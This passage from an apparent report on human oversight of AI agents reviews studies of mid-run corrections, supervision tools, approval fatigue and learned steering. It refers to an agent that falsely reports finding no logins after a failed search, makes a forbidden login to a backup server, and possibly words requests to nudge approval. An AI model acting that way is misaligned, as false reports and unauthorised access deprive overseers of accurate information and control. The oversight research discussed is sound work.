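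### Whether models take in late information

A correction helps only if the model uses it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), the first large test of this, compared full instructions in one message with conversations in which the details emerged gradually. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower in the conversations according to the abstract, and 35% lower according to a figure caption. Once the models had gone wrong, they did not recover. Their best results were somewhat worse in the conversations, but most of the decline came from less consistent results.

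Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, agree that performance drops but argue that the models misjudge what the user wants rather than lack the ability to do the tasks. They report that a method based on this idea substantially reduced the drop. Under either explanation, giving the complete instruction in a single message works better, which supports restarting with a full brief when an investigation has gone badly wrong. But these tests began with incomplete requests, whereas an engineer who corrects a false finding has usually given clear instructions from the start. The 39% drop is therefore a poor estimate of how much a correction would reduce performance.

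Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, came closer to the engineer's situation by inserting a correction while the model was reasoning. They first recorded a model's complete reasoning on a maths or programming problem, then cut it off at points from 10% to 90% of its length and added a fact that changed the answer. In one problem, the added fact was that a jury's scores started at 1, not 0.

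Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. One common cause was what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, where the model questions the correction and continues with the original problem. At the 30% point, they attribute roughly 80% of the errors after an update to self-doubt, although GPT-OSS showed little of it.

Adding a few sentences after the correction largely prevented this on the easier maths problems. These sentences were written as the model's own thoughts and stated that the user had provided the update and that the model needed to revise its reasoning. On competition maths and programming, they only partly solved the problem. Putting the correction in a new user message worked slightly less well, but better than inserting it into the reasoning without the extra sentences.

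Many providers do not let customers write in the model's reasoning, so an engineer usually has to correct the agent with an ordinary message. The finding still suggests that the message should say where the correction comes from. "I opened the result from step 25 and it is an error message" gives the agent less reason for doubt than "I don't think that's right", and the agent can check it.

Continuing after a correction usually took less reasoning than starting again. On programming problems, GPT-OSS never used more than 110% of its original reasoning in total, even when the correction came near the end. When asked to hurry on hard problems, some models abandoned their reasoning almost at once, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. An engineer who corrects an agent during an outage should therefore avoid asking it to be quick.

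These tests used single problems without tools, on models whose reasoning the researchers could edit. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested agents that worked on websites. They removed or changed part of each of 165 tasks, let the agent begin, and supplied the missing information at 60% of the length of an uninterrupted run. The table shows the results when the message added a requirement.

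| Model | Success without the message | Success with the message | Tasks that succeeded only without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.3% | 55.2% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.3% | 44.2% | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 38.2% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11.5% | 29.7% | 5 |
| Qwen3 | 8.5% | 26.7% | 2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8.5% | 21.8% | 5 |

When a message during the run corrected a mistake in the request, Opus's success rate rose from 2.4% to 53.9%. The agents could clearly use late information, and the message rarely caused a run to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. Zou and colleagues conclude that strong models still find interruptions difficult, but this comparison doesn't measure how difficult. It compares runs that received the missing information late with runs that never received it, so some of the remaining failures might have happened even with the full request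 from the start.

An agent can read a correction and still fail to apply it. In one failed run, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when it learnt that the journey should start at a place called Randyland. An agent may acknowledge such a message but leave the old starting point in the map's "From" field, and so report times for the wrong route. A successful agent changed the field and recalculated the route. In an investigation, the outdated item could be a saved filter, a half-finished query or a table of results made before the correction.

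Most agents that succeeded did so within about ten actions of the message. An engineer can therefore check early whether a correction has worked by looking for a changed query, not just an acknowledgement. If the agent is still working from the old assumption after ten actions, going back or restarting is probably better than waiting.

The missing information also helped when the researchers split it across three messages. Opus succeeded in 5.5% of tasks with none of the messages and 41.8% with all three. DeepSeek did slightly worse with three messages than with two, which Zou and colleagues interpret as later updates interfering with earlier ones. The difference is one task out of 165, so it could easily be chance.

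The main limitation of these experiments is that the runs were short. Uninterrupted runs averaged 11 to 15 actions in the tests that added a requirement, and 18 to 19 for Claude Sonnet and Haiku in the tests that corrected a mistake. A message sent 60% of the way through therefore arrived after roughly seven to eleven actions. In a longer run, a false claim has had more time to influence other decisions by step 40, and by step 150 the harness may have summarised it as an established fact. The experiments also tested only corrections added to a run, so they don't show whether returning to an earlier step would have worked better.

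### Finding the mistake in time

Before engineers can correct a mistake, they have to find it among hundreds of steps. AgentGUI, which Zhao and colleagues built at ETH Zurich, displays each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. For each agent, the engineer can open a feed that separates reasoning from tool calls and results, a timeline of how the agent spent its time, the commands it ran, and the files it produced. The engineer can interrupt the agent's current turn by typing a message. The engineer can also edit the task description, but the agent reads the change only after its turn ends. Since a turn can last for hundreds of steps, a message is the better way to send an urgent correction.

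Zhao and colleagues asked eight people to answer questions about finished runs, such as what the agent had produced or how it had spent its time. Each person used AgentGUI for one run and an existing dashboard for another.

| | Existing dashboard | AgentGUI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 145 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Correct answers | 80% | 93% |

The gain in accuracy is less certain than the gain in speed, because one score of 50% pulled down the dashboard's average. The participants also knew what to look for, and the quiz told them where to find it. A supervisor looking for a false premise usually has neither advantage, because the search starts without a question and the relevant error message may be fifteen steps before the sentence that looks odd.

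Even a 90-second lookup is slow compared with the pace of an agent. If four agents each complete a step every 30 seconds, they produce 480 steps an hour. In that hour, an engineer who did nothing else could look up 40 facts, or one for every twelve steps.

The study doesn't show whether seeing the agent's reasoning helps, because both displays contained the same kinds of information and differed only in presentation. It also didn't ask anyone to correct an agent during a run. To test the value of visible reasoning, two groups would need to supervise the same live runs with the same tool calls and results, with only one group also seeing the reasoning. Researchers could then compare how many mistakes each group corrected, how soon, and how often people interrupted an agent that was right. No such experiment seems to have been published. The case for showing reasoning to supervisors therefore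 rests on what the text contains and on developers' own accounts, such as the complaints about Gemini, rather than on measured improvements in steering.

### Attention and over-trust

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that over half of its agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention. This figure covers only successes, so it doesn't show how many failed tasks a timely correction would have saved. It also doesn't show whether people noticed the problems themselves or the agents asked for help. Answering an agent's question takes much less attention, because a person can do it without having followed the run.

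Some agents require a person to watch while they handle sensitive material such as email or bank accounts. Feng and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee attention, and compare it with cars that make drivers keep their hands on the wheel. Drivers can do that while thinking about something else. An engineer who has watched an agent make 100 sensible queries has good reason to expect the next one to be sensible too, which makes a bad query harder to notice.

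Frequent approval requests can have the same effect. Suppose an agent asks permission for each of 200 steps, two of which are harmful. An engineer who approves everything will be right 99% of the time but will stop neither harmful step. The log will still contain 200 approvals, so a later reader may think someone checked each step. Feng and colleagues add that an agent might nudge people towards approval, for example by how it words its requests.

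Many systems let users decide which actions need approval. When investigating the security alert, the agent could read logs automatically but would need the engineer's approval to log in to another machine. This rule would have stopped the forbidden login to the backup server, but it would not have caught the false claim about the password, because writing a sentence doesn't need approval.

People also need time to understand a request well enough to judge it. "May I skip the remaining servers?" looks harmless to an engineer who doesn't know the history. A better request would include the evidence, in this case the login search and its result, so that the engineer could see the error message without looking for it.

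### Choosing the moment

An engineer who can look closely at only a few steps does best to choose those where a correction would most change the result. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* tries to estimate automatically which steps those are. A supervising model reads the agent's progress after each step and quickly judges whether to intervene. It reasons at length and writes a message to the agent only if that judgement passes a threshold.

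To train the quick judgement, the researchers returned to steps from earlier runs, tried several messages at each, and let the agent finish. They then measured how much the messages changed the result:

q = (|R₁ − b| + |R₂ − b| + … + |R_G − b|) / G

Here b is the average score without a message, G is the number of messages tried, and R₁ to R_G are the average scores after each one. Suppose an agent succeeds 40% of the time if left alone at step 25, and three different messages change this to 80%, 70% and 20%. The differences are 40, 30 and 20 points, so q is 30 points. q is zero at a step where no message makes a difference.

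The formula ignores whether a difference is positive or negative, so a high value means that an intervention matters, but it could help or harm. The third message in the example halved the agent's chance of success. An engineer who intervenes at a step with a high value should word the message with particular care.

The researchers tested the supervising model on seven sets of research questions and compared it with planning beforehand and with checking the answer afterwards. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how closely their wording matched the correct answer. Without supervision, the agent averaged 42.7.

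| Form of supervision | Change in score, untrained supervisor | Change in score, trained supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Plan before the run | +1.0 | +3.2 |
| Check after the run | −1.1 | +2.2 |
| Steering during the run | +1.8 | +6.7 |

The trained supervisor achieved its gain with an average of 0.93 interventions per question. With a lower threshold, it intervened more often and the total gain rose to 17.1 points, but each intervention achieved less. The first figure is more relevant for a person with limited time.

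In a harder test, a team of five agents did worse when an untrained supervisor intervened every time one agent handed work to another. The average score fell by 7.1 points, and the number of turns rose from 9.2 to 24.1. With training, the same supervisor raised the score by 5.3 points. An engineer who reacts to every doubtful sentence could similarly keep an agent busy with explanations.

The supervisor in these tests was always a model, newer and slightly larger than the agent it supervised, so some of the improvement may have come from its better knowledge of the answers. The results support intervening during a run, but they don't show that a person could learn to pick the right moment. The unsupervised runs averaged only 6.4 turns, so the estimates may not hold for runs of hundreds of steps.

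AgentGUI's automatic manager is simpler. It turns the task into a list of criteria, checks the agent's record and files against them, and sends the agent back to work with a report of what is missing. Zhao and colleagues tested it on small models that had to produce 15 files from a synthetic patient's records. After one audit, the completion rate rose from 44% to 78% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 92% to 98% for a 9-billion-parameter one. The smaller model had often tried to save files where it wasn't allowed to, and the audit listed these files as missing.

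This worked much better than the bare instruction to continue that Xia and colleagues gave their search agents, probably because the agent learned from the report what was wrong. But the scoring software checked only whether the files existed. A manager of this kind might flag a missing section on logins in the final report on the security alert, then accept a new section that reported no logins even if there had been some.

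A model could also alert the engineer to moments that need attention instead of correcting the agent itself. This would leave the decision to someone who may know things that are not in the logs. Simple rules could catch some of the same moments. A harness could pause a run when a query returns an error and the agent then reports that it found nothing, or when the agent is about to rule out a line of inquiry. In the password case, the first rule would have alerted the engineer at step 25, before the agent made any decision based on the failed search.
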